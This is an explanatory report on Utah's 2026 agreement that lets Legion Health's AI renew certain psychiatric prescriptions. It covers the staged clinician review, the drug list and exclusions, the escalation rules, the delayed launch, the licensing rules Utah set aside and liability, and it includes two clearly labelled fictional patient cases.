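# Utah's authorization of Legion Health's AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions

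## What Utah approved and where the pilot stands

In March 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system renew certain psychiatric prescriptions, at first with a clinician checking every case and later without. The system belongs to Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic based in San Francisco. It may renew prescriptions for people in Utah who are stable on a drug that a clinician has already prescribed and who want to keep taking it at the same dose. Most of the drugs are common treatments for depression and anxiety. On 2 December 2026, Legion said it still planned to launch at the end of the year.

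The pilot needed approval from the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), the part of the Utah Department of Commerce that runs such pilots, and the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), which licenses health professionals. They used a regulatory mitigation agreement, a time-limited contract under which Utah relaxes named rules for one company's AI product on set conditions. Some kind of exemption was necessary because the law does not ordinarily allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as the Associated Press noted in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

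Human review of the AI's decisions decreases in stages. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement, a licensed physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and must reach the same decision as the AI in more than 98% of them. For the next 1,000 requests, the review comes afterwards and the agreement rate must exceed 99%. If Legion meets both thresholds, the state then requires review of only a random monthly sample, so a clinician may never see some of the later requests. *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform* (Pennic, 2026) puts the sample at 5% to 10% of cases. Clinicians still take over cases that fall outside the AI's limits, and patients can ask for a clinician at any time.

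### How a renewal differs from other prescribing

In the United States, a psychiatric prescription normally begins with an evaluation, in which a psychiatrist, family doctor or other clinician with prescribing rights talks to the patient, makes a diagnosis, and chooses a drug and dose. The clinician often adjusts one or the other over the first weeks or months. The prescription covers a fixed supply, commonly 30 or 90 days, and may include refills, which the pharmacy can dispense without going back to the prescriber. Once the refills run out, the pharmacy needs a new authorization, called a renewal, to continue the same drug at the same dose. The patient or the pharmacy sends a request, and the prescriber looks at the record and approves it, asks a question, or asks to see the patient first. Legion's service is for renewals, though journalists and Utah officials often call it a refill service.

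Psychiatry involves many renewals because so many of its drugs are maintenance medications, which people take for months or years to keep a condition under control. A typical one is sertraline (Zoloft), which belongs to a widely used class of antidepressants called selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs). In a launch post on the *Legion Health* page of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, Legion's founders complain that a patient who is doing well on such a drug may still have to wait days or weeks, pay for a visit and chase the pharmacy. They give no figures for how often this happens, and they sell a product meant to fix it. But the basic complaint is understandable, since a renewal takes some of a clinician's time even when nothing about the patient has changed.

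The pilot excludes controlled substances, which are drugs under extra legal restrictions because of their potential for abuse. In psychiatry these include benzodiazepines such as alprazolam (Xanax) and most stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Drugs that are not controlled can also be risky. Patients on lithium, for example, need regular blood tests because an effective dose is close to a poisonous one. The agreement also excludes lithium, antipsychotics, and any drug that needs new laboratory work or heart monitoring before it can be safely renewed, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026).

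Human clinicians still make the diagnosis, choose the drug and set the dose. The AI decides only whether anything has happened since the last prescription that would make renewing it wrong, which is still a clinical judgment. OAIP's grounds for escalating a request to a human clinician include the patient becoming suicidal or pregnant, showing signs of mania, or developing a severe side effect. Because the system can only renew prescriptions, it cannot start someone on the wrong drug, but it can continue a drug that a clinician would have stopped or delay one that the patient needs.

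Utah's regulators distinguish between renewing a prescription and starting a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* groups Legion with Doctronic and August AI, two other companies that have renewal pilots. The office puts Nolla Health, whose AI may diagnose mild acne and treat it with topical medicines, in a separate class under closer scrutiny, reasoning that starting a treatment "carries higher clinical responsibility."

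### Whether the AI "prescribes"

Many headline writers overlooked the difference between renewing prescriptions and practicing psychiatry. Tangermann's *AI Psychiatrist*, published on the news site Futurism, announced "AI psychiatrists — with prescription pads" before explaining that the chatbot can only renew drugs that a human had prescribed. The term "AI psychiatrists" is wrong because a psychiatrist evaluates people and decides how to treat them, and Legion's AI is not allowed to do either.

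Saying that the AI "prescribes" is more accurate than calling it a "psychiatrist", though still only partly right. A renewal is a fresh authorization, and the pharmacy acts on it as it would on any other prescription. According to OAIP, in the second phase of the renewal pilots the AI may send that authorization straight to the pharmacist. At that point, no clinician has read the patient's answers or decided that the patient should have another supply. Two legal scholars, Aaron and Robertson (2026), had already described an earlier system of the same kind as a prescriber in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, which is about Doctronic, whose AI also started with renewals.

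Every prescription still carries the name of a licensed physician, the prescriber of record. According to OAIP, the physician approves it "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system." Under a protocol, the physician approves a set of rules in advance, and the software applies them to patients the physician may never have heard of. It is probably most accurate to say that the AI issues renewals under a physician's name.

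Utah has allowed Legion's AI to issue prescriptions but forbidden it to choose a treatment. This fits awkwardly with how the profession describes AI's growing clinical role. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026), updated on 26 March, describes AI moving from office work into clinical decisions, from evaluating symptoms and recommending treatments to potentially issuing prescriptions. That sequence might suggest that a system would be allowed to recommend treatments before it could issue prescriptions.

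The company has encouraged the broader reading. On its Y Combinator page, Legion calls itself the first company ever with regulatory authorization "to let AI prescribe psychiatric medications." That appears to conflict with Doctronic's earlier authorization, since Aaron and Robertson name antidepressants among the almost 200 drugs on Doctronic's list. Further down the page, the founders claim more cautiously that Legion is, to their knowledge, the first *mental health company* with approval for AI to provide medical care, and they describe the task as renewals.

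### From the signing to the planned launch

The public record gives these dates, all in 2026:

- **Mid-March:** The parties sign the agreement, by TechRepublic's account.
- **27 March:** The New York Post runs a story on the approval. Legion's founders later link to it from their launch post on the Y Combinator page, where they also invite readers to join a waitlist for early access.
- **Around 1 April:** Utah posts the agreement. TechRepublic, writing on 8 April, dates this to the previous week.
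- **3 April:** The technology site The Verge reports the approval, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, and wider coverage follows.
- **2 December:** Legion announces $17 million in new funding and says that it plans to launch the Utah pilot by the end of the year, as Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reports.

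Readers who followed the story only in the spring could easily have concluded that the service was running. The Gentle Light, a small site summarizing the March coverage, said the pilot would begin the next month. On 3 April, ChatAI's *AI-Powered Prescription Refills Roll Out for Mental Health Care* (2026) reported that Legion had launched the pilot and that the service "began rolling out this month." The same day, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, added the approval to its database of AI incidents and hazards. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry, *Utah Approves AI Chatbot to Renew Psychiatric Medication Prescriptions* (2026), covers experts' warnings about what might go wrong and records no injury to a patient.

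Legion's own wording probably caused some of the confusion. In their launch post on the Y Combinator page, the founders wrote that the company "is rolling out" AI-led renewals in Utah and described the work as "in production," a software term for a system in live use. In the same post, however, they directed prospective patients to a waitlist. These statements are consistent with a company that had permission and was gathering customers, but they don't establish that anyone had received a renewal.

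The December announcement deserves more weight than any of this. It is more recent, and it comes from the company, which was addressing investors and future customers and had no obvious reason to play down its progress. A company already running the service would be unlikely to announce a plan to start it. Nothing since then points to a launch. Pennic, writing on 4 December, describes the pilot's rules in the present tense but reports no starting date and no patients. *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's official page for the pilot, likewise says patients "can request a refill in minutes" but gives no launch date or count of requests.

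At the start of December 2026, Legion had Utah's authorization but had not launched. There is no public sign that its AI has renewed a prescription for any patient in Utah, so there are no results. Neither Constantin nor Pennic gives a reason for the delay.

### What the delay does to the 12-month term

Utah granted the mitigation for 12 months. OAIP's summary gives that length but not the start date, which matters a lot after such a long delay.

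The best guide to how Utah counts a pilot's term is the contract it wrote for Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's (OAIP) *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term "beginning on the date this agreement is executed," meaning the date it is signed. The state appears to have counted the months of preparation as part of that term. OAIP dates it from October 2025 to October 2026, although by Constantin's account Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions only in January.

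If Legion's contract has the same clause, its term ends in mid-March 2027. This is an inference from a related agreement, and Legion's term could run from a different date. If the inference is right, a launch on 31 December would leave about ten and a half weeks, roughly a fifth of the year that Utah granted.

That is very little time for the staged review. Legion would need to handle between three and four requests a day to finish the first 250 before mid-March, which seems manageable, but about 17 a day from the start to finish all 1,250. A patient who renews every 30 days would make two or three requests in that time, and one who renews every 90 days would make only one, so 1,250 requests would require between 500 and 1,250 patients. The agreement covers only Utah residents who are physically in the state when they use the service, according to TechRepublic, so Legion cannot draw on the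 nearly 10,000 people Constantin reports it has treated in Texas.

A late start does not entitle the company to less checking. OAIP writes that clinical pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule," and that a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. It is therefore quite possible that the first term will end while a clinician is still approving every renewal in advance, or soon after that stops. The AI might do very little of what drew the headlines, renewing psychiatric drugs without anyone checking first, before March 2027.

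The state would also learn less than it intended. OAIP says these pilots are meant to gather data on real use before Utah permanently changes its law. It requires monthly reports from Legion, but ten weeks would yield only two or three. OAIP's own annual report to the Legislature is due before 30 November. The 2026 deadline passed before Legion had any patients in the pilot, and the next comes about eight months after the presumed end of the term. Ten weeks is also short for maintenance treatment. Many patients would have only one renewal, which would give little evidence of how they would fare if software handled their renewals for a year.

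An extension could fix most of this. A company may ask for 12 more months, and OAIP may grant up to two such extensions. Legion presumably plans to ask, since it would be unlikely to launch in late December for only ten weeks. Officials would then have to decide by mid-March, with perhaps two monthly reports to go on, and quite possibly before the AI had sent any renewals to a pharmacy unchecked.

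## Which patients and drugs qualify, and how a request is handled

When Legion launches, its AI may renew only the drugs on a short list permitted by the agreement, called a formulary, and only for patients who meet certain stability rules. Utah publishes the signed contract, but most of the details in circulation come from OAIP's summaries and from journalists who read it. These accounts mostly agree, but they differ on a few points, including the number of drugs on the list.

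### The formulary

TechRepublic names 13 drugs, all of them treatments for depression, anxiety or both:

| Class | Drugs | What the class treats |
|---|---|---|
| SSRIs | Fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, citalopram, paroxetine | Depression, and anxiety disorders such as panic disorder |
| Serotonin and norepinephrine reuptake inhibitors (SNRIs) | Venlafaxine XR, desvenlafaxine, duloxetine | Depression, often anxiety, and in duloxetine's case some chronic pain |
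| Norepinephrine and dopamine reuptake inhibitor | Bupropion SR and XL | Depression |
| Sedating antidepressants | Trazodone, mirtazapine | Depression, especially in people who sleep badly |
| Non-benzodiazepine anxiety drug | Buspirone | Long-lasting general anxiety |
| Antihistamine | Hydroxyzine | Anxiety, and itching from allergies |

The letters XR, SR and XL mark tablets or capsules that release the drug slowly.

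Hart, in The Verge's *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*, puts the total at 15 and attributes that figure to the agreement. Bupropion SR and XL are separate products, and counting them separately would bring TechRepublic's list to 14. TechRepublic also introduces its list with "including", so it may have left out the last entry, which could be another drug or a second form of one already listed.

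Fifteen is the best available figure for the number of drugs Utah approved for Legion in March. OAIP, however, writes in its answers to common questions that its formularies run from roughly 20 to roughly 200 drugs. The list of 200 is Doctronic's, but the office does not say whose list has 20, and it may have rounded Legion's 15 up. Pennic, writing in December, names only fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, venlafaxine XR and duloxetine, and appears to present them as the whole list. They are probably examples, though Legion could be planning to start with fewer drugs than Utah allows. Utah could still change the list, since it has already removed two drugs from Doctronic's.

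Some of the 15 drugs fit the idea of a maintenance medication better than others. A patient normally takes an SSRI every day, so a reviewer learns very little from a renewal request. Many people take hydroxyzine only when they feel anxious, so someone who finishes a bottle faster than usual may be getting worse. Doctors prescribe trazodone at low doses for sleep, probably more often than for depression. The agreement excludes hypnotics, the class of drugs made for sleep, but evidently allows trazodone.

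### Why the other drugs are excluded

As a general rule, OAIP is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer could do more serious or less reversible harm. The list of excluded drugs follows that rule fairly closely.

The ban on controlled substances, which guards against misuse and dependence, also covers common hypnotics such as zolpidem (Ambien). People who suddenly stop taking benzodiazepines after long use can have seizures. The Psychopharmacology Institute notes that joint guidance recommends gradual tapers fitted to the individual and warns against abrupt stopping. Legion's AI cannot taper doses. If it renewed a benzodiazepine at the same dose, it might prolong dependence, and if it passed the request to a clinician who was slow to reply, the patient might go into withdrawal.

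Patients taking antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, often need someone to examine them. The State of Oregon's *Monitoring Schedule Second Generation Antipsychotic Medications 2025* (2025) lists several movement disorders among the drugs' side effects. One is tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements that can become permanent. Clinicians can track it by examining the patient and rating the movements on a standard scale. The schedule also covers falls in blood cell counts, and it calls for an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with drugs that affect heart rhythm. A patient typing answers to a chatbot can't provide most of this information and may not have noticed the movements.

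The agreement separately names lithium, valproate and clozapine, all of which require blood tests. Valproate, a mood stabilizer, can damage the liver and can cause birth defects if taken during pregnancy. Clozapine, an antipsychotic, can cause a dangerous loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. An AI that asked only how the patient felt could miss any of these problems until the patient was seriously ill.

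The general exclusion of drugs that need new laboratory work or an ECG is harder to apply, because some drugs on the formulary need these tests only for certain patients. Citalopram can disturb the heart's rhythm, particularly at high doses and in older people, so a doctor might order an ECG for one patient but not another. To make the same distinction, the AI would need information about the patient's heart and other medicines.

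Venlafaxine and the other SNRIs can raise blood pressure, which can be checked without a laboratory or an ECG, but someone has to measure it with a cuff. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), David Nau, a professor of pharmacy administration at Ohio Northern University, says that Doctronic's AI cannot take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. The same limit presumably applies to Legion's AI and venlafaxine.

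All these exclusions concern the drug that the patient wants to renew. They don't obviously exclude someone who gets lithium from a psychiatrist and asks Legion for sertraline, even though the two drugs can interact and the person probably has a more complicated illness than Utah had in mind. OAIP does require the AI in its renewal pilots to refer a case to a physician when its clinical complexity exceeds agreed thresholds, which may cover this. The pharmacist might also notice the other drug in the patient's dispensing records, but that works best if the patient uses only one pharmacy.

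### Who counts as stable

The patient must live in Utah, be in the state when using the service, and opt in. The original prescription does not have to come from Legion. OAIP expects the company to get the original prescriber's details when it verifies the prescription, and to give them to a pharmacist who asks.

According to Hart, the agreement excludes patients who have recently changed dose or medication and those who have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. The first rule makes sense because antidepressants usually take several weeks to work, and their US labels warn that children and young adults may have more suicidal thoughts in the first months of treatment and after a change of dose. The risk of suicide is also high in the weeks after a patient leaves a psychiatric hospital, so waiting a year is cautious.

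Hart does not say how many weeks count as "recent". A cut-off of two weeks would admit many people whose treatment had not settled, while three months would exclude most of them. The hospital rule is clearer, but it would miss the many people who go through a severe episode, or even attempt suicide, without a psychiatric admission. The screening questions would have to identify them.

Patients must also see a clinician after ten refills or six months, whichever comes first. The six months will nearly always come first, because the ten-refill limit matters only if each refill covers less than about 18 days. A patient with 30-day supplies could have roughly six renewals between visits, and one with 90-day supplies could have two. OAIP accepts in-person or telehealth visits if the clinician holds a Utah license.

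Six months seems a reasonable interval for someone who has been well for years, and is probably stricter than many clinics' own practice. It also means that if the AI keeps renewing a drug the patient no longer needs, a clinician will have a chance to question it within that time.

### From the request to the pharmacy

Patients have to start the process themselves, through a service for which Legion plans to charge a monthly subscription. Nau, speaking about Doctronic, expects that requirement to limit how many people use such systems. Many patients learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy then usually contacts their regular prescriber. Patients who start the process after taking their last tablet also have none left to take if a clinician needs time to resolve a query.

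Legion must first tell the patient that they are interacting with generative AI, and the patient must agree to continue. According to Pennic, the patient then supplies a government ID and a selfie, and the system checks that both show the same person. This makes it harder to obtain drugs in someone else's name, but it also excludes people who have no ID or no suitable phone.

The patient then proves that the prescription exists, for example with a photograph of the label or pill bottle. A pharmacy label normally shows the patient's name, the drug, the dose, the prescriber and the date, which is most of what the AI needs to repeat the prescription. But the label would not show if the clinician had since told the patient to stop taking the drug, or if another doctor had added one that interacts with it.

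The screening questions are supposed to find such changes. Hart reports that they cover the patient's symptoms, side effects and whether the drug is working, and then suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. OAIP calls the questions "targeted", so there may be extra ones for particular drugs. Bupropion would be a good candidate, because it can cause seizures and is unsafe for people who have developed an eating disorder. Hart's list also omits life events. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on the editorial board of Drug Topics, objects that a sudden event can mean a psychiatric drug needs adjusting, and doubts that an AI could handle that. The questions would reveal a bereavement or a lost job only if it had already affected the patient's symptoms.

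Almost all of the AI's information about a patient's current health comes from the patient. Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, told Hart that the process "does not rely on a single self-reported answer to unlock treatment." That may well be true, since the AI also has the ID and the photograph and can compare one answer with another.

If the answers raise no concern, the AI decides to renew, subject to the staged clinician review. If something is wrong, the patient is "quickly connected to a clinician," according to OAIP. Legion must report the number of denied renewals each month, which implies that some requests will be refused. OAIP's summaries don't make clear whether the AI can refuse a request by itself or only a clinician can.

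The pharmacist receives a prescription with a physician's name on it. Drug Topics, citing Legion's agreement, reports that the prescription must also carry a notice that it came from an automated system. A pharmacist with doubts can send the case back to a clinician, and Legion must provide a direct line to a licensed professional for such cases. This could be a strong safeguard, because the pharmacist is the one person who always handles the prescription before the patient gets the drug. However, pharmacists work from the prescription and their own records, and may not see what the patient told the chatbot.

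The original prescriber may never hear about the renewal. Nau raised this problem with Doctronic, where a patient's own doctor would learn of a renewal only by looking for it. OAIP doesn't mention any notice to the original prescriber in its description of Legion's process either. If there is none, a psychiatrist who expected a patient to come back when the tablets ran out could lose that prompt for up to six months.

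### When the AI must escalate

TechRepublic, Pennic and OAIP between them give these grounds for handing a request to a clinician:

- suicidal thoughts or signs of self-harm
- signs of mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood, or of hypomania, its milder form
- pregnancy, or a change related to it
- a severe side effect, or another sign that the drug may be causing a problem
- worsening symptoms, or a drug that has stopped working
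- a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription
- unclear or conflicting information, or a case too complex for the agreed thresholds
- a request outside the AI's scope, such as one for a different dose
- a request for human review from the patient, who need not give a reason, or from the pharmacist

In most of these situations, the right answer could be something other than yes or no. For example, doctors tend to avoid paroxetine in early pregnancy because of a possible link with heart defects in the baby, but stopping an antidepressant can bring the depression back. A clinician can discuss the risks and change the drug. Legion's AI is not even allowed to cross-taper (gradually lower one drug while introducing another).

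OAIP says it writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less." This aim is sensible but hard to achieve fully, because each escalation uses the time of a clinician Legion pays, and the company's whole case for the product is that it saves such time.

It is less certain how soon a clinician will respond. OAIP writes that the AI will "immediately escalate" dangerous cases. TechRepublic reports a looser target in the agreement, under which urgent reviews should reach a provider queue within 24 business hours. Both can be true if the AI flags the case at once and the company then has time to route it. But the target, as TechRepublic describes it, covers only the time until the case joins the queue, and a clinician might open it later.

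The phrase "24 business hours" is also ambiguous. If a patient finishes the questions at 5 p.m. on a Friday and every weekday hour counts, the case must be in the queue by 5 p.m. on Monday. If only the hours of an eight-hour working day count, the deadline is 5 p.m. on Wednesday. A public holiday would add a day to either deadline.

That delay would be acceptable for many escalations. A patient with a mismatched label and a week of tablets left can wait until Wednesday. It would be far too long for a patient who has just reported suicidal thoughts, since a suicidal crisis can become lethal within hours. That patient's safety over the weekend would depend much more on what the chatbot did in the next minute or so than on whether the case reached a queue on Monday. The chatbot could ask whether the patient had a plan and the means to carry it out, give the number of the national crisis line,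 988, or alert a clinician on call. Neither OAIP's summary of the agreement nor TechRepublic's article describes this step, but OAIP says it has applicants revise their emergency pathways before approval, so Legion probably has one.

Ordinary care may not do better at finding these patients. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart that most psychiatrists are probably happy to renew a prescription without an appointment unless the patient or the drug worries them. Such a renewal may not include any questions about suicide, so Legion could identify some patients their own clinic would have missed. But asking helps only if someone acts on the answers. A patient who reports suicidal thoughts and then hears nothing for three days may well conclude that answering honestly only delayed the prescription.

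Escalating a request also doesn't settle whether the patient gets more of the drug while waiting for review. A 90-day supply could be dangerous for a suicidal patient, particularly if the drug is venlafaxine or bupropion, which are more toxic in overdose than most SSRIs, but withholding the drug could interrupt treatment just when the patient needs it. A clinician would have to read the case before deciding, for example, to supply one week of tablets and arrange a call.

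### Two invented cases

The following patients are fictional, and some details of how the system would respond are guesses based on the published rules.

A 38-year-old teacher in Ogden has taken 100 mg of sertraline a day for two years. Her family doctor saw her two months ago and did not change the dose, which has been the same for more than a year. She has eight tablets left and no refills. She agrees to use an AI and photographs her driver's license, her face and the bottle. The name on the label matches hers, and the drug is on the formulary. She reports that her mood is steady, the drug is working, and she has no significant side effects or thoughts of harming herself. She also says she is not pregnant. She has never been in a psychiatric hospital.

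None of this triggers an escalation, so the AI renews the sertraline at 100 mg. If hers is among the first 250 requests, a clinician reads her answers before the prescription goes out. If it comes later, the prescription goes straight to her pharmacy, perhaps within minutes. She should have her new tablets before her current ones run out, without a phone call or visit that would probably have changed nothing. The pilot is meant for patients like her, and her renewal seems to carry little risk.

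If her doctor had raised the dose from 50 mg to 100 mg three weeks earlier, she would probably no longer qualify. But if she photographed an old 50 mg bottle and did not think to mention the change, neither the label nor her answers would show it. The AI could then renew a dose that her doctor had decided was too low, unless Legion had access to her pharmacy records or the pharmacist noticed the newer prescription.

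The other patient is a 26-year-old man in Salt Lake City who takes venlafaxine XR for depression. He submits his request at 5 p.m. on a Friday, with three capsules left. His ID and label are in order, and he reports no side effects. When the chatbot asks how the medicine is working, he types that he has never felt better. In response to further questions, he says that he sleeps three hours a night without feeling tired, that he has started two businesses this month, and that his friends keep telling him he talks too fast.

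These answers suggest mania. Antidepressants can trigger or worsen it in people with bipolar disorder, many of whom are first diagnosed with depression, so renewing his prescription could harm him. Because he has no complaints, a system that asked only about low mood, side effects and whether the drug was working would have approved the renewal. The AI also asks about mania, so it sends his case to a clinician and does not send a renewal to the pharmacy.

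The clinician has to make several decisions that Utah doesn't allow the AI to make. The man may need an urgent assessment, and perhaps lithium or an antipsychotic. He probably has to stop taking venlafaxine, but stopping suddenly often causes dizziness and nausea, so he may need to reduce the dose gradually. He will take his last capsule on Monday. His case reaches the queue that afternoon under the shorter reading of the 24-hour target, but under the longer reading it may not arrive until Wednesday, when he will already have missed two doses without anyone's advice.

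Kious warns that a chatbot may make it easier for patients to adjust their answers until they get the result they want. A man who feels wonderful and wants his medication could submit a new request instead of waiting for a clinician, and this time say that he sleeps eight hours. To prevent this, Legion would have to keep his first answers and block new requests until a clinician had spoken to him.

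## Which rules Utah set aside, and who is responsible for harm

If Legion's AI renewed venlafaxine for someone who was becoming manic, the patient could sue over any resulting harm. But the state has agreed not to penalize the company simply for letting software authorize renewals, and it may also have agreed not to discipline the physician named on the prescription. Utah's contract with Doctronic is the fullest published example of such an agreement, and it shows which powers the state gives up and which it keeps. Federal law is a separate problem because Utah cannot relax it.

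### Where the power comes from

The Utah Legislature created OAIP in 2024 through S.B. 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, and authorized it to sign regulatory mitigation agreements. Before its agreement with Doctronic, OAIP had signed agreements with ElizaChat, which has a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

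OAIP cannot grant mitigation alone. It doesn't license or discipline health professionals, so its promise to overlook unlicensed practice would give a company little protection. DOPL does both, which is why it must also sign.

When Legion signed in mid-March 2026, the act's 2024 wording was still in force. It defined regulatory mitigation as terms on restitution to users, time to correct a violation before penalties, reduced civil fines, and "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology. A promise not to enforce licensing law at all goes well beyond the first three, so it has to rest on the last. The act also mentioned requirements that an agreement had "expressly waived or modified", so lawmakers evidently expected some waivers.

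H.B. 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), strengthened the legal basis for setting rules aside. It defines a mitigation agreement as one that permits a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use. It took effect on 6 May, about seven weeks after Legion signed its agreement.

The amendments also require the head of the relevant agency to sign each agreement; the old law mentioned only the agency. Each agreement must now state what the company has to tell consumers and what it has to report so that OAIP can audit it. Lawmakers added a milder kind of contract, the joint interpretation agreement, which clarifies how a law applies to an AI product. They also removed OAIP's duty to work with companies on benchmarks and assess outcomes. This may change little in practice, because OAIP says that it and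 the regulating agency still approve every benchmark.

To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that it has a plan to monitor risks, and that the test is suitably limited in scale. The product must also offer "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". This standard is low, and probably has to be, because the program exists to gather evidence that nobody has yet. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks it is too low for prescribing. He argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah should have required Doctronic to provide data on renewals before the launch.

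### Vetting before and after Legion signed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now describes a four-step review for clinical pilots, and says that outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. Some of this came too late for Legion:

| Part of the review | In place when Legion signed? |
|---|---|
| OAIP studies the AI's role, the relief requested and the main risks | Probably |
| Outside clinicians assess safety and the supporting evidence | Yes, as general practice |
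| The Medical Licensing Board's AI working group comments | Probably not |
| The company revises its proposal in response | Yes, at least for Doctronic |
| Approved third parties carry out clinical and technical vetting | No, new proposals only |

The best evidence on timing is the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter that the directors of OAIP and DOPL sent to the Medical Licensing Board on 21 April 2026, after members had objected to Doctronic's pilot. The directors invite the board to comment on "upcoming healthcare proposals" and say they look forward to involving it more. Legion had signed about five weeks earlier. OAIP dates the working group only to "earlier this year", so the group could have existed when Legion signed, but the letter reads as though the board's part in vetting was just beginning. The board's role is advisory, so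 it has no veto in any case.

Legion's proposal therefore depended heavily on the outside clinicians. According to the letter, OAIP consults practicing specialists in the relevant field, which for Legion should have meant psychiatrists. Clinicians suggested many changes to Doctronic's plan, and the final version included many of them, so the review was more than a formality. But OAIP doesn't name Legion's reviewers or say what they recommended, so it is hard to judge how demanding they were.

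In an undated presentation to the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, OAIP asked for help vetting about 40 new proposals.

### What Doctronic's contract sets aside

OAIP, DOPL and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025. Schedule A of the contract allows Doctronic's AI to authorize a licensed pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription. DOPL agrees not to enforce certain rules as long as Doctronic follows the contract.

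One of the rules Utah set aside is the ban on practicing without a license. The state's Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL) waives enforcement only for the renewals that the contract describes. It could still enforce the ban if Doctronic's software diagnosed an infection and prescribed an antibiotic.

The AI must still follow most of the telehealth rules. Utah ordinarily doesn't let a telehealth provider prescribe based only on an online questionnaire or a medical history supplied by the patient. Under Schedule A, Doctronic's AI counts as complying with this rule if it follows the workflow in the company's proposal, which adds checks of the patient's identity, the label and pharmacy records. Unlike a human provider, it does not have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.

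Telehealth providers must also know what medical help is available near the patient, including emergency services. Doctronic's AI meets this duty by following its escalation rules. That may be an acceptable substitute for a service renewing asthma inhalers, but it would be a much larger concession for a psychiatric service, because a suicidal patient may need to know where to find help that night.

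Schedule A also protects individual clinicians. DOPL agrees not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider working for Doctronic whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. This protection applies only if the provider does not interact directly with the patient or another health care provider.

Some protection of this kind was probably necessary. A physician who let an unlicensed person issue prescriptions under the physician's name would normally risk discipline, and few would take that risk for an AI. Oddly, though, the condition seems to remove the protection from a physician who phones the pharmacist about a doubtful renewal, but not from one who never looks at the case. Physicians who review requests in the first phase are probably not protected either, since they do more than lend their names. So the clause would matter most later, once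 the AI can send renewals without a prior check.

This is hard to reconcile with the state's public assurances. OAIP tells patients that named professionals are responsible for what the AI does and that "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched." For Doctronic, the standards still exist, but DOPL has agreed not to enforce them against a named prescriber who is not involved in the patient's care. OAIP also tells people to take complaints about a practitioner's conduct to DOPL, so a complaint that the named physician never looked at the request would go to the agency that has agreed not to act on it.

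Legion's contract probably has terms similar to Doctronic's, though the protection for physicians is unconfirmed. The Utah Department of Commerce's summary mentions a waiver of "specific" DOPL enforcement over the use of AI to authorize telehealth renewals, which fits the licensing and telehealth clauses in Doctronic's contract. Neither the summary nor TechRepublic's account of the agreement mentions a waiver for the named prescriber. A matching clause still seems likely, because Legion also needs physicians to serve as named prescribers and the same two agencies approved both pilots within five months.

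### Who would pay if a patient were harmed

DOPL's promise does not bind patients, so an injured patient could sue the company, the physician or both. Doctronic's contract preserves any legal remedy that a user or third party has against the company, and the state gives the same assurance for Legion in its summary. But by law the state is not responsible for claims arising from a participant's work, and Doctronic must also cover any such claims against OAIP or DOPL.

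A patient who has the right to sue could still lose. In an ordinary malpractice case, the patient must show that a clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and caused an injury. A physician who approved a protocol months earlier might argue they never had a relationship with the patient. Lawyers could also argue over whether to judge the AI against a competent psychiatrist or under the rules for defective products.

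The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems with it. Courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI bears the same responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet," says Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Mello was speaking about Doctronic, but the same uncertainty applies to Legion.

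Utah officials seem to agree that the question is open. Their presentation to the medical board lists liability, professional conduct and unlicensed practice among the policy areas people have asked them to examine. It also lists Mello as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

Suppose the AI worked from an old label and renewed the fictional Ogden teacher's sertraline at her previous, lower dose, and her depression returned. If she sued, her lawyer could argue that a careful prescriber would have checked the pharmacy records. Legion could reply that she had not mentioned the dose change, and that depression sometimes returns even at the right dose. Even if Legion had clearly made a mistake, she might struggle to prove that the mistake caused her relapse.

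OAIP says that before enrolling anyone, a company must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure itself. An insurance policy better protects a patient who wins a lawsuit, because self-insurance depends on the company's finances, and a start-up can fail before the lawsuit ends. Doctronic says it has the first malpractice policy of its kind for AI. Legion's choice does not appear in the state's summary or in Constantin's report on Legion's funding.

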